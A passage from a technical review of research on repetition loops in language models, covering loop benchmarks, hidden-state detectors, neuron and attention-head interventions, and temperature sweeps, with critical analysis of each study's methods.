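Long written solutions give a model more opportunities to fall into a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) followed loops from their first signs to word-for-word repetition, mainly in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DS-Qwen-14B. DS-Qwen-14B is a version of Qwen trained further on solutions by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The weights did not change, so every recorded difference between looping and normal generation came from the text the model was processing. The recordings can still show how activations change as a loop forms, and whether the activations contain signs of the loop before the text visibly repeats.

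### Problems that provoke loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark of 700 problems written by GPT-5, with 100 of each of seven kinds. Three kinds require long calculations (square roots, long division and Newton's method), often to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require long chains of logic: the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and puzzles in which people deduce hidden numbers from each other's announcements.

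The study distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a block of digits repeats until the copies add up to more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, one or more whole sentences repeat.

Some of the published sample problems are faulty. One asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The correct answer is exactly 9,999, with 700 zeros after the decimal point, which counts as a numerical loop if each digit is a token. The path-planning sample has no solution because the rules forbid every point whose coordinates sum to 3. Each move changes the sum by one, so any path from a sum of 0 to a sum of 36 must pass through such a point. In one number puzzle, everyone can see the other numbers in their row and knows the row's total, so they could find their own number by subtraction, yet nobody can work it out for 35 rounds.

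Duan and colleagues describe filters for answer length and reasoning depth, but none for whether a solution exists. LoopBench therefore partly measures what models write when a problem has no solution, and its loop rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen-7B | open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
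| DS-Qwen-14B | open, reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | open, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | open, base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | open, instruction-tuned | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | closed, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

The open models ran at T = 0.6 and looped despite a mild penalty on tokens already used, which is a standard countermeasure. The closed models, which date from 2025, ran with their providers' default settings, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable. Loops were much rarer on two established benchmarks. DS-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of LoopBench but on only 2 of 30 competition math problems and 7.5% of 200 graduate-level questions.

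Numerical loops are about as common in base models as in reasoning models, but statement loops occurred in at most 3% of the texts from the open base and instruction-tuned models, compared with 4 to 45% for the open reasoning models. Sampling settings also affect the two kinds differently. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1 and the top-k cutoff from 5 to 30, statement loops in DS-Qwen-7B fell from 61% to 4%, but numerical loops only halved. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose from 20% to 39% with the same change.

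### From onset to lock-in

One published case shows how a statement loop starts. Qwen3-32B was solving a puzzle in which twelve people accuse or vouch for one another, and exactly two assignments of truth-tellers and liars fit all the statements. The model found both, then wrote that such puzzles usually have one solution, so there must be a mistake. It tried another approach and got the same two assignments. After a few rounds of this, it repeated the same paragraph word for word.

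At the start of verbatim repetition, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops sharply towards zero. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and 0.008 for a split of 99.9% to 0.1%. The highest logit rises at the same point. The formula for loop length under sampling assumes a constant gap between the token that continues the loop and competing tokens, but these recordings suggest that the gap widens early in a loop.

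*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) shows that repeated text in the context is enough to produce this rise in token probability, even when the model did not generate the repetition itself. The experimenters gave a model a fixed prefix followed by many copies of one sentence about a cemetery, and recorded the probability of each next token. The probabilities soon levelled off close to 1.

Duan and colleagues also took a token that recurs in every cycle, such as "But" at the start of a paragraph, and compared its activation vector at each layer with the one from the previous cycle. In later cycles, the cosine similarity approached 1 and the distance between the vectors fell almost to zero. The shrinking distance is stronger evidence that the activations converged, since two vectors can point the same way and still differ in length.

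This result supports the guess that activations in a phrase loop settle into a cycle with the same period as the text. The theorems about single repeated tokens do not prove this. The model still passes through a different state for each token of the phrase, and only the difference between one repetition and the next disappears. This is expected of an unaltered network that receives nearly the same recent text each time. Duan and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it a collapse of the internal state and, in one caption, a complete blockage of information updates.

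They attribute the persistence of loops to a V-shaped pattern of attention, in which most of the attention goes to the first few tokens and the latest 128. Once the latest 128 tokens are all copies, the model bases its prediction mostly on copies, which makes another copy more likely. This is plausible, but the same pattern occurs in normal generation, so it can't by itself explain why some texts loop and others don't. The explanation also fits short loops better than long ones, because when the repeated passage is longer than 128 tokens, the previous copy of the current token lies outside the recent window, and some heads must attend further back to continue the loop.

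Sampling affects how easily a model leaves a loop. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) divided solutions into paragraphs and counted those that nearly duplicated an earlier one. The table shows the share of such paragraphs in DS-Qwen-7B's solutions after repetition began.

| Problems | T = 0 | T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 98% | 77% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 90% | 22% |
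| Competition maths (AIME25) | 82% | 14% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 43% |

Duan and colleagues' description of loops as nearly inescapable fits greedy decoding. At T = 0.6, however, most of the later paragraphs in three of the four sets were not near-duplicates.

### Similar sentences before identical ones

Duan and colleagues found that looping texts repeat similar sentences before they repeat any verbatim. For each looping text, they averaged the last layer's hidden states within each sentence and grouped the averages into 200 clusters with K-means. The sentences were already alternating among a few clusters before the first verbatim repetition. One cluster contained both "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem".

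They call this semantic circularity. However, those two sentences also share an opening, a tone and several words, so the clusters may partly reflect vocabulary rather than meaning. Because each text is clustered as a whole, the loop also helps define the clusters used to describe the sentences before it. The plots show a pattern in hindsight, and only for selected cases.

A model can also circle because it goes back to check a step, so circling is not necessarily a sign of failure. *Topology of Reasoning* (2025), the source of the clustering method, found about five cycles per solution in a reasoning model on GSM8K, while the base model's paths seldom returned to an earlier cluster. It links cycles to better performance.

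The period just before a statement loop also contains unusually many words such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and these words receive an unusually large share of attention. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping with 50 non-looping texts and concluded that the shift in attention drives the loop. But the two measurements are not independent, because twice as many such words will receive about twice as much total attention even if the attention to each one stays the same. Attention per word would be a better test.

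### What a near-perfect classifier shows

Duan and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier to tell looping from normal text using hidden states alone. In DS-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy was between 0.991 and 0.998 for both kinds of loop. The lowest scores were 0.95 to 0.97, for numerical loops in DS-Llama-8B. Duan and colleagues conclude that a loop is a distinct internal state.

However, a short program that searches the text for repeated strings would detect loops at least as accurately as the linear classifier, because the study defined loops as repeated strings. Nikolaou and colleagues could reconstruct the text from hidden states, so those states must contain information about obvious repetition. The classifier's high accuracy shows only that this information is also easy to extract.

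High accuracy is also easier to reach when the examples are nearly identical. Hidden states from late cycles differ very little, so if one text contributes states to both the training and test sets, the classifier is tested on near-copies of its training data. Assigning each text entirely to one set avoids this. A harder test would add harmless repetition, such as a song with a refrain or a table with a fixed row format, and check whether the classifier can still distinguish it from a loop.

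The classifier of Xie and colleagues uses only the hidden state at the paragraph break. Its accuracy in DS-Qwen-7B was 78 to 94%, on a harder task that includes near-repetitions. Xie and colleagues describe the models as self-aware of being trapped, but the classifier's success shows only that the hidden state contains information about repetition, which is much less than awareness.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can score highly without detecting loops early. Every looping response in the paper's data ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, so a rule that checked only whether a response had reached the limit separated looping from healthy responses almost perfectly. That rule could never detect a loop before the limit was reached.

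### Warnings before the loop

A warning that comes before the text repeats is more informative, because a search for repeated strings cannot provide it. Duan and colleagues applied their linear classifier to each new sentence of a solution and fed its score, xᵢ, into a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score of normal text. Scores below r lower the sum, but never below zero, so only a sustained run of high scores makes it grow. Suppose r is −2 and four sentences score −2.5, −1, 0 and 1. The sum after each sentence is 0, 1, 3 and 6. The detector raises an alarm when the sum has been above a threshold for several sentences in a row. With a threshold of 2 and a requirement of two sentences, it would raise the alarm at the fourth sentence.

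Across eight models, the detector warned of 64–76% of statement loops in advance and gave false alarms in 24–34% of texts that never looped. Successful warnings came on average 37–51 sentences, or about 1,300–1,900 tokens, before verbatim repetition. When the detector did not require several sentences in a row, it caught 72–86% of loops, but the false alarm rate rose to 40–62%.

Duan and colleagues describe these false-alarm rates as low, but half the responses in the test sets were loops. If only 3% of responses looped, a detector that caught 76% of loops and raised false alarms on 28% of normal responses, the rates for DS-Qwen-14B, would raise about 295 alarms per 1,000 responses, of which 23 would be correct. False alarms can also inflate the lead times, because a detector that often fires on normal text will sometimes fire long before a loop by coincidence, and that warning counts as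 an especially early success.

The false alarms are also more frequent than expected from the calibration. The threshold was at least 1.2 times the highest sum in a set of normal texts, and the calibration used 50 normal texts per model. A new text of the same kind should exceed the highest of 50 earlier values only about 2% of the time. A rate of 24 to 34% suggests that the normal texts in the test differed from the calibration texts, perhaps in length, or that the maximum was computed differently.

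De Negri and colleagues ran a stricter test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to raise an alarm from 256 tokens before a loop onward, and chose thresholds in advance so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses would trigger one. Reviewers checked by hand where each loop in the test set began. The classifiers were compared with alarms at random positions.

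In Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B, the first alarm came before the loop in more than half of the looping responses that had an alarm, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. In Mistral-7B, most first alarms came after the loop had begun. Simple measures of repeated text or next-token entropy gave early warnings hardly more often than random alarms did. Hidden states therefore contain signs of an approaching loop that these simple measures miss, at least in two of the three models. Those signs come from the text so far, so a more capable method of analysing the text might also find them.

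How well a classifier detected loops was only loosely related to how well it predicted them. In Apertus, classifiers at every layer separated looping from healthy responses well, scoring above 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the classifier at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before a loop as the one at the worst layer. Near-perfect detection, such as Duan and colleagues report, therefore doesn't show that a classifier can warn of a loop before it starts.

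### Paths into the repetitive region

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (August 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues plotted how activations move as a text enters a loop. For each of 23 models, they used a classifier to select between 20 and 61 MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished repetitive from non-repetitive text, then applied PCA to these neurons. The first two principal components form the axes of a map, where each point is coloured by whether repetitive or ordinary examples are more common there. A trajectory on the map shows the position of one text at each token.

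The trajectories come from teacher forcing, and the background excludes the plotted text. A typical trajectory starts among the ordinary examples, moves towards the repetitive region and stays there once the loop is established. In several of the nine published activation plots, this move begins during the first occurrence of the passage that later repeats. The detector marks the loop only at the second occurrence.

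Because attention is causal, activations during the first occurrence of a passage cannot depend on the second, so something in the earlier text must have caused the move. The passage may be a stock phrase or closely resemble something the model wrote earlier.

However, all nine texts ended in a loop. Showing that the movement predicts repetition would also require measuring how often ordinary texts move in the same direction and then continue normally. Wang and colleagues present the trajectories as qualitative illustrations and do not count such cases.

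A repeat of the analysis measured how much each neuron contributes to its MLP's output, instead of how active it is, because a very active neuron may have little influence. The overall movement towards the repetitive region was the same, but the paths had different shapes.

### The same loop from two prompts

The studies above compare loops with normal text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) instead compares loops with each other, keeping the repeated text identical. It uses Pythia, a family of open models, and reports mainly on the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

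Each of 16,000 human-written sentences was cut to its first 50 characters, and the model continued it for up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding. The continuation ended in a loop 82% of the time. The rate was 99% for the 70-million-parameter version and 83% for the 6.9-billion-parameter version, which was tested on 1,000 sentences. The two larger models' loops were typically about 25 tokens long.

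Each loop yielded two prompts. The natural prompt was the original text up to the start of the loop, and the repeated prompt was the looping passage written twice. Both prompts led the model to produce the same repeated tokens, so any difference between the recordings comes from what preceded the loop.

The first difference was in confidence, measured by the probability of each token in the loop. After natural prompts, the probability was high and the entropy low from the first cycle. With the repeated text alone, the probability started much lower and rose steeply, and the entropy dropped sharply after the second cycle. After several cycles, the two conditions were nearly the same.

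Part of the early gap comes from how Mahaut and Franzon chose the prompts. They kept a natural prompt only if greedy decoding produced the loop, so every token of the loop was the model's first choice. In the other condition, the first copy appears with no context, so no model could predict it well. The later convergence is more informative. The different openings matter less as copies fill the context, which the argument about attention over repeated tokens predicts.

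For each attention head, they then trained a linear map from its output to the vocabulary and computed a score that is positive if the output favours the token that continues the loop over the most likely alternative. Four heads stood out. In the table, L4H4 means head 4 in layer 4.

| Head | After natural prompts | After repeated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | jumps at cycle 2, then fades | strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
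| L9H9 | falls slowly after cycle 2, still about 0.15 at cycle 8 | falls below 0 by cycle 8 |
| L8H12 | settles near 0.15 | negative |
| L10H2 | never above 0.05 | settles near 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 respond in both conditions, but after natural prompts they peak only at cycle 2, when the context contains two copies. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the loop itself then triggers the copying mechanism that a repeated prompt triggers from the start. Most other heads somewhat support the loop after natural prompts. After repeated prompts, most are close to neutral, and a few push increasingly towards breaking the loop, with scores as low as −0.18.

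These scores measure what a head's output would predict on its own, not what the model would do without that head. The linear maps also come from ordinary text and may be less accurate on highly repetitive text. The contrast was weaker in the smallest model, which relied on the same two heads in both conditions. The largest model's pattern was similar to that of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, but its results are less certain because Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced precision.

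The third comparison used top-p sampling. With several copies in the context, the model usually kept repeating after both repeated and natural prompts. It stayed close to the original passage after repeated prompts, even at high values of p, but often repeated something else after natural ones. In one example, greedy decoding produced an endless advertisement for a *Mortal Kombat* download. After the repeated prompt, the advertisement stayed the same at p = 0.2, 0.6 and 1. After the natural prompt, the model advertised a different film at p = 0.2 and wrote an ordinary sentence about superhero films at p = 0.6.

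The change at p = 0.2 is surprising because the predictions were so confident. Under the usual rule, top-p sampling at 0.2 can depart from greedy decoding only where the top token has a probability below 20%. This could happen at the first word of a new film title. Average confidence over the whole cycle can be high even when one token is uncertain, and that token largely determines whether the loop continues.

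Mahaut and Franzon write in their discussion that sampling tends to change the repeated tokens after repeated prompts, which contradicts their results section and the example. Their measure of repetition is also lenient, since it counts any text with a single repeat. The difference in what gets repeated is therefore better supported than any difference in how often repetition occurs.

The three comparisons are good evidence that repetition does not correspond to a single internal state. The same words can occur with different probabilities and different active heads, depending on how the loop began and how many copies the context already contains. A numerical loop in a square root and a statement loop in a logic puzzle probably differ even more, because their text also differs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) also separates short, exact loops from numbered lists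 that degenerate, and the 200 prompts in *LoopGuard* (2026) explicitly instruct the model to keep revising its interpretation of a story.

The repetition condition in Ugail and Howard's experiment may therefore average over several internal states, even among the runs that did loop. Recordings would be comparable only if they matched in the number of copies in the context and the position within the cycle.

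## Changing single components to start or stop repetition

A recording can show that a neuron or attention head is active during a loop, but not whether it helps cause the loop. The component might only be responding to the repeated text, or even counteracting the repetition, as a few heads in Mahaut and Franzon's recordings seemed to do. An intervention tests this by changing one component and leaving the rest of the model alone. If silencing a neuron makes the repeated token less likely on a fixed text, the neuron was raising that token's probability. Because the text is fixed, the effect comes through the model's computation rather than through a change in the text.

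Most experiments then let the altered model generate text and count how many outputs still end in a loop. The alteration can change earlier words, which then affect later ones, so the count can change even if the component has no special role in repetition. A fair test therefore also needs to make the same change to randomly chosen components.

### Repetition neurons

In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that become more active when a text starts to repeat. A neuron here is one of the intermediate values inside an MLP, and Gemma-2B has 294,912 of them. Each of four small models generated 1,000 texts in which the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals. Hiraoka and Inui compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the second copy began with its average over the next 30. They used the term "repetition neurons" for those with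 the largest increase. Most of these were in the last layer, with a smaller group in the middle layers.

They then took 100 new repetitive texts per model and set these neurons to zero from the start of the second copy. The number of texts that repeated fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and zeroing random neurons had less effect. In the opposite test, they added 1 to the neurons' activations partway through texts that had not repeated. This caused more repetition than the same change to random neurons. In one example, Gemma-2B finished its sentence and then began to copy sentences from before the intervention. The neurons seem to encourage copying from the context in general.

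Hiraoka and Inui attribute roughly 30% of repetition to these neurons, but the effects of removing separate groups of neurons need not add up to the effect of removing them together. If either of two groups can sustain a loop alone, removing one has no effect, but removing both ends the loop. Activating random neurons also made many texts repeat, so general disturbance explains some of the result. Because the neurons are selected only by their activity, they can include some that reduce repetition.

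### Repetition neurons and induction heads

Induction heads are the other obvious candidates, but models also need them for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) compared induction heads with repetition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In five tasks, the model had to tell sequences with a pattern, such as "X H X H", from sequences without one. The prompt contained ten solved examples with the meaningless labels "Foo" and "Bar".

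They silenced 250 repetition neurons at a time, in the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. Separately, they removed the 3% of heads that scored highest on a test for induction. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of patterned sequences the model labelled correctly.

| Pattern | Early neurons | Middle neurons | Late neurons | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
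| X H X H | −0.7 | −3.8 | −43.4 | −76.7 |
| V D D D | −0.6 | −2.2 | −55.9 | −77.1 |
| X B V B X | +0.5 | −7.0 | −68.0 | −75.4 |
| fruit, animal | −1.0 | −1.5 | −38.0 | −53.1 |
| vegetable, vehicle | −1.7 | −5.2 | −59.3 | −63.2 |

Depth clearly matters, but these figures overstate how much ability the model lost. Removing the induction heads improved its accuracy on unpatterned sequences, by 38 points in the third task, so part of the drop is a shift towards answering "no pattern". It is also unclear how many heads were removed, because the losses given in the text for removing three heads are almost the same as those in the table for removing 3% of heads, which would be 31.

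When Doan and colleagues removed the late neurons and the induction heads together, the model lost more than 90% of its correct answers on patterned sequences in three of the five tasks. They infer that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the neurons as often working downstream of the heads.

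However, the joint result is weak evidence for a cascade, because independent contributions would produce a similar loss. If the intact model labels nearly every patterned sequence correctly, then in the first task removing the late neurons leaves 56.6% of the correct answers and removing the heads leaves 23.3%. If the two effects are independent, removing both would leave 0.566 × 0.233, or about 13%, a loss of 87%. The same calculation gives losses of 90% and 92% for the next two tasks.

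Doan and colleagues also tested 100 texts that originally ended in repetition. Silencing the late neurons reduced repetition by up to 40%. Removing 3% of the heads reduced it sharply, but repetition rose again when they removed more, and removing random heads also reduced it somewhat. Silencing the middle neurons offered the best compromise, reducing repetition with little harm to in-context learning. In translation, silencing the middle neurons changed the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by less than one point. Silencing the late neurons lowered the score by 4 to 12 points.

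### Dominant heads and repetition features

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about induction heads in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times. The models usually repeated it too many times, and overshot by far more when the requested number was large. With rare tokens, they often stopped too early.

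To find the heads responsible for copying, they used activation patching. The model first processes a text in which token B follows token A and A later occurs again. It then processes a corrupted version, with a random token in place of B. The experimenter reruns the corrupted text with one head's activation taken from the first run and measures how far the logit of B recovers:

importance = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

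If the logit of B is 10 in the original run, 2 in the corrupted run and 6 after patching, the head's importance is 0.5. Wang, Yin and colleagues treat the top 2% of heads as induction heads. They call a generation step "toxic" when these heads account for at least 65% of the total importance of all heads.

They argue that toxicity sustains itself and causes the entropy of the next-token distribution to collapse. Their inequality requires entropy to fall at every toxic step by at least a fixed fraction of its maximum value, which can't continue for long. With a fraction of 0.065, for example, entropy would be below zero after 16 steps, which is impossible. They also say that dominant heads suppress the others, but the heads' outputs are added together, so a large output can outweigh the rest without changing them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* nevertheless presents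 toxicity as an explanation of loops.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, changed features instead of heads or neurons. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature. They strengthened one feature at a time in GPT-2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and scored the resulting text from 0 to 1 by how often words recurred. They called a feature a repetition feature if the score reached 0.4.

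In layer 9 of GPT-2-small, strengthening all of these features raised the average score on questions that ask for lists from 0.37 to 0.72. Strengthening the same number of random features left it at 0.37. This comparison is partly circular, because the features were selected for producing this effect. Switching the features off is a better test, and doing so lowered the score to 0.19. The score hardly changed on ordinary questions, which produced little repetition to begin with.

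The features found most consistently were related to names, times and mathematics. A model pushed hard towards names may write the same name again and again without any general tendency to repeat. Yao and colleagues report that an ordinary feature about political campaigns similarly made "president" appear consistently. A score based on single words can't distinguish overuse of a topic's words from a loop, and the threshold of 0.4 was barely above the normal score for lists.

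### When a model cannot keep repeating

Conversely, a model asked to repeat one word may eventually stop and write unrelated text. Yona and colleagues trace this failure to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive a disproportionate share of attention.

The first token can attend only to itself, which lets the early layers detect it. When a word is repeated many times, the state of a late copy approaches the state the word has when it stands alone at the start of a text, as the paper's theorem on repeated tokens predicts. The circuit that creates the attention sink then treats the copy as another first token, and the model may stop predicting the word.

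Yona and colleagues also found sequences without repeated tokens that disrupt the same circuit. They fixed the failure with a targeted patch to the activations, which didn't reduce the model's overall performance. This is good causal evidence, but only about how a repetition ends. The same repeated text can both strengthen induction heads' support for another copy and disrupt the attention sink, and the outcome depends on the balance between these effects.

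### Editing four Gemma 4 models

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* is the most detailed test of edits to single components. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues changed the weights of four models in Google's Gemma 4 family. These models sometimes loop when asked for long lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. In one list from E2B, the smallest model, every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

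To find candidate neurons in three of the models, they recorded a text that looped and gave each neuron n this score:

score(n) = −Σₚ aₙ(p) × ∂log P(loop token) / ∂aₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation at position p. The derivative measures how strongly a small increase in that activation raises the log-probability of the loop token. Their product estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. For example, if the activation is 2 and the derivative is 0.3, the position contributes −0.6 to the neuron's score, so removing the neuron should multiply the token's probability there by e^−0.6, or about 0.55. Neurons with negative scores support the loop, and those with positive scores oppose it. Scoring every neuron takes one forward and one backward pass, which is much faster than removing them one by one. But the estimate assumes that the derivative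 stays constant as the activation falls to zero.

The 26B model needed a different method because it is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for experts that this model selected far more often inside a loop than before it. In all four models, they tried many edits and chose the final ones based on how often complete responses looped and how well the models did on general benchmarks.

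On the prompts used to choose the edits, loops fell from 51 to 6 in 512 responses. Lazaridis and colleagues then fixed the edits and tested them with new random seeds on six new prompts. As a control, they made five random edits to each model, applying the same operation to the same number of components in the same layers. The table gives the number of loops in 96 responses per model. The figures for random edits are averages calculated from the reported rates.

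| Model | Selected edit | Unedited | Random edits | Selected edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | one neuron reversed, one amplified | 6 | 4.6 | 1 |
| E4B | three neurons zeroed | 18 | 14.6 | 2 |
| 26B | three experts removed | 9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 | 8.6 | 3 |
| All four | | 46 | 33.4 | 12 |

The evidence is strongest for E4B, where the selected edit did better than every random one, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. In the 26B model, the selected edit did no better than random ones. Overall, random edits also left fewer loops than no edit. Some of this difference could be chance, but any edit that changes the sampled text may also steer it away from a loop.

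The test provides little evidence about other tasks, because all the loops came from the four of its six prompts that were rewordings of earlier ones. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, never caused a loop, even in the unedited models. When the analysis allows for differences between prompts, the overall reduction is 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 18.0), and the interval for each model includes zero.

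Reversing a single neuron in E2B eliminated all 13 loops on the original prompts. On the new prompts, it reduced them only from 6 to 4, preventing five loops but causing three others. The two-neuron edit in the table did better, but when the edited model reasoned first, it ended its response within the limit in only 33 of 48 cases, down from 44. None of the four models showed a statistically detectable decline on general benchmarks.

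### Where a loop shows and where to edit it

In E2B, the layers that most influence a loop token may be a poor place to intervene. In one loop, the model predicted "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", with a probability of 0.99997. Removing the MLP output of layer 13 lowered this to 0.017, and removing the attention output of layer 14 or the MLP output of layer 15 lowered it almost to zero. Yet silencing layer 15 neurons that supported the loop gave a worse result, because the model settled on another constellation. The best edits were in layers 10 and 12, where removing attention or MLP outputs had almost no effect on the probability of "Scor".

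Silencing the crucial neuron in layer 10 changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.0001. Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that the neuron's influence is tiny at each token and builds up over hundreds of them. The effect at each token may also be larger than this change suggests, because the probability is already close to 1. At 0.99997, the loop token is about 10.4 logits ahead of all the alternatives combined, and reducing this lead by a whole logit would only lower the probability to 0.99992.

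The experiment used top-p sampling with p = 0.95, so a loop becomes permanent once every token in it has a probability above 95%. An effective edit must either make one of those tokens much less likely or change the text before the loop is established. This may be why a test inside an established loop was a poor guide to the best layer.

### One circuit or many routes

If each model had a dedicated repetition circuit, the same components should matter in most of its loops. Lazaridis and colleagues tested this by recomputing the scores for six loops each in E4B and the 31B model. The layer whose removal most weakened the loop never matched the layer they had edited. Within the edited layer, neuron rankings barely agreed between loops, even those from the same prompt. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, was 0.056 in E4B and 0.122 in the 31B model.

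The top of the rankings was more consistent. On average, two loops from the same prompt shared about 10% of their 100 highest-ranked neurons in E4B and 20% in the 31B model. E4B has 10,240 such neurons per layer, so chance would give about 1%. Some neurons therefore matter in more than one loop, although most of the ranking is specific to one loop. Saturation may add to the disagreement, because the derivative of log P shrinks in proportion to 1 − P. A loop token with a probability of 90% could count over 3,000 times as much as one at 99.997%, so a few uncertain tokens might determine much of the ranking.

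Models can also reach a loop by another route when one is blocked. Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 of E2B that most supported the loop stopped 9 of its 13 loops, but the other 4 settled on different constellations. Removing five or ten experts from the 26B model worked no better than removing three.

A comparison within the 31B model also seems to support separate routes, but less convincingly, because the number of neurons targeted could explain the result. Targeting neurons that ranked highly for both of two prompts worked poorly, but these shared sets contained at most 33 neurons. Targeting a combination of separate sets for each prompt, 1,062 neurons in total, removed every loop in reasoning mode. A single ranking of 1,000 neurons based on both prompts left only one loop in 64 responses.

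The evidence suggests that repetition arises through many routes that share some general copying mechanisms. Induction heads and late repetition neurons contribute to loops, but they also support in-context learning, so they are not dedicated to repetition. Mahaut and Franzon also found differences between heads for the same repeated words, which fits this view. The random edits complicate this picture because an edit that changes an earlier word can prevent a loop without affecting any of these routes.

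Tests with longer responses show how much repetition can remain after a successful edit. E2B and E4B continued to do well with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The table combines results for the 26B and 31B models on three difficult prompts, with 96 responses before the edits and 96 after.

| Outcome | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Detected loop until the limit | 43 | 22 |
| Other text until the limit, mostly self-correction | 23 | 55 |
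| Response ended by itself | 30 | 19 |

The edits halved the number of loops, but fewer responses finished. For instance, the models kept revising an episode title they could not recall, without settling on an answer. Similarly, editing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B removed the repetition from 111 of 181 repetitive responses, but 54 of those 111 still ran to the length limit. Additional training against loops removed the repetition from all 181, but 113 still ran to the limit.

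The underlying problem in such cases may be a missing fact, which an edit that suppresses repetition cannot supply. Lazaridis and colleagues also tried removing experts that were active during the 26B model's long self-corrections. Removing them stopped the late loops but caused new ones in five of eight attempts to list the original Pokémon, a prompt on which the unedited model had never looped.

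## Temperature sweeps and sampling noise

Raising the sampling temperature is a simpler remedy for loops than editing neurons, and it doesn't change the weights. Temperature can affect activations only through the generated text, so a temperature sweep is a direct way to study how that text affects activations. However, most sweeps measure only the text.

### Loop rates from T = 0 to T = 1

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition. They drew 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive units of text) at least 20 times.

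All nine models looped at low temperature, and the loops largely disappeared as the temperature rose. The table gives the share of looping responses at T = 0 for six of the models, under the main criterion and two alternatives. The two OpenThinker3 models learned from the solutions of their teacher, QwQ-32B.

| Model | 30-gram, 20 times | 30-gram, 60 times | 10-gram, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% | 89% |
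| DS-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% | 74% |
| DS-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% | 49% |

Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the loosest criterion had flagged as looping, and nearly all were false positives, such as solutions that reused one algebraic expression. Under the two stricter criteria, larger models in each family loop less.

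A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the gap between the smaller student's 30% looping rate and the teacher's 4% to errors in learning. The inference is sound, but that student is about a twentieth of the teacher's size, so the comparison does not show how much of the error comes from copying a teacher and how much from the student's smaller size.

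Models generally looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy responses on the 20 hardest problems, compared with 13% on the 20 easiest. Two versions of Phi-4-reasoning were the exception. They looped more on easy problems, often after finding the answer, when they repeatedly announced that they would now present it.

### Why loops disappear but long answers remain

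At a temperature of 1, the smaller models mostly stopped looping but still wrote longer solutions than the larger ones. To explain this, Pipis and colleagues trained transformers with about 85 million parameters on an artificial task with known correct probabilities.

The task uses a star graph in which a start node leads to a root, and five paths lead from the root to five leaves. The model reads the list of connections, with randomly assigned labels, and the name of the goal leaf. It then writes a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

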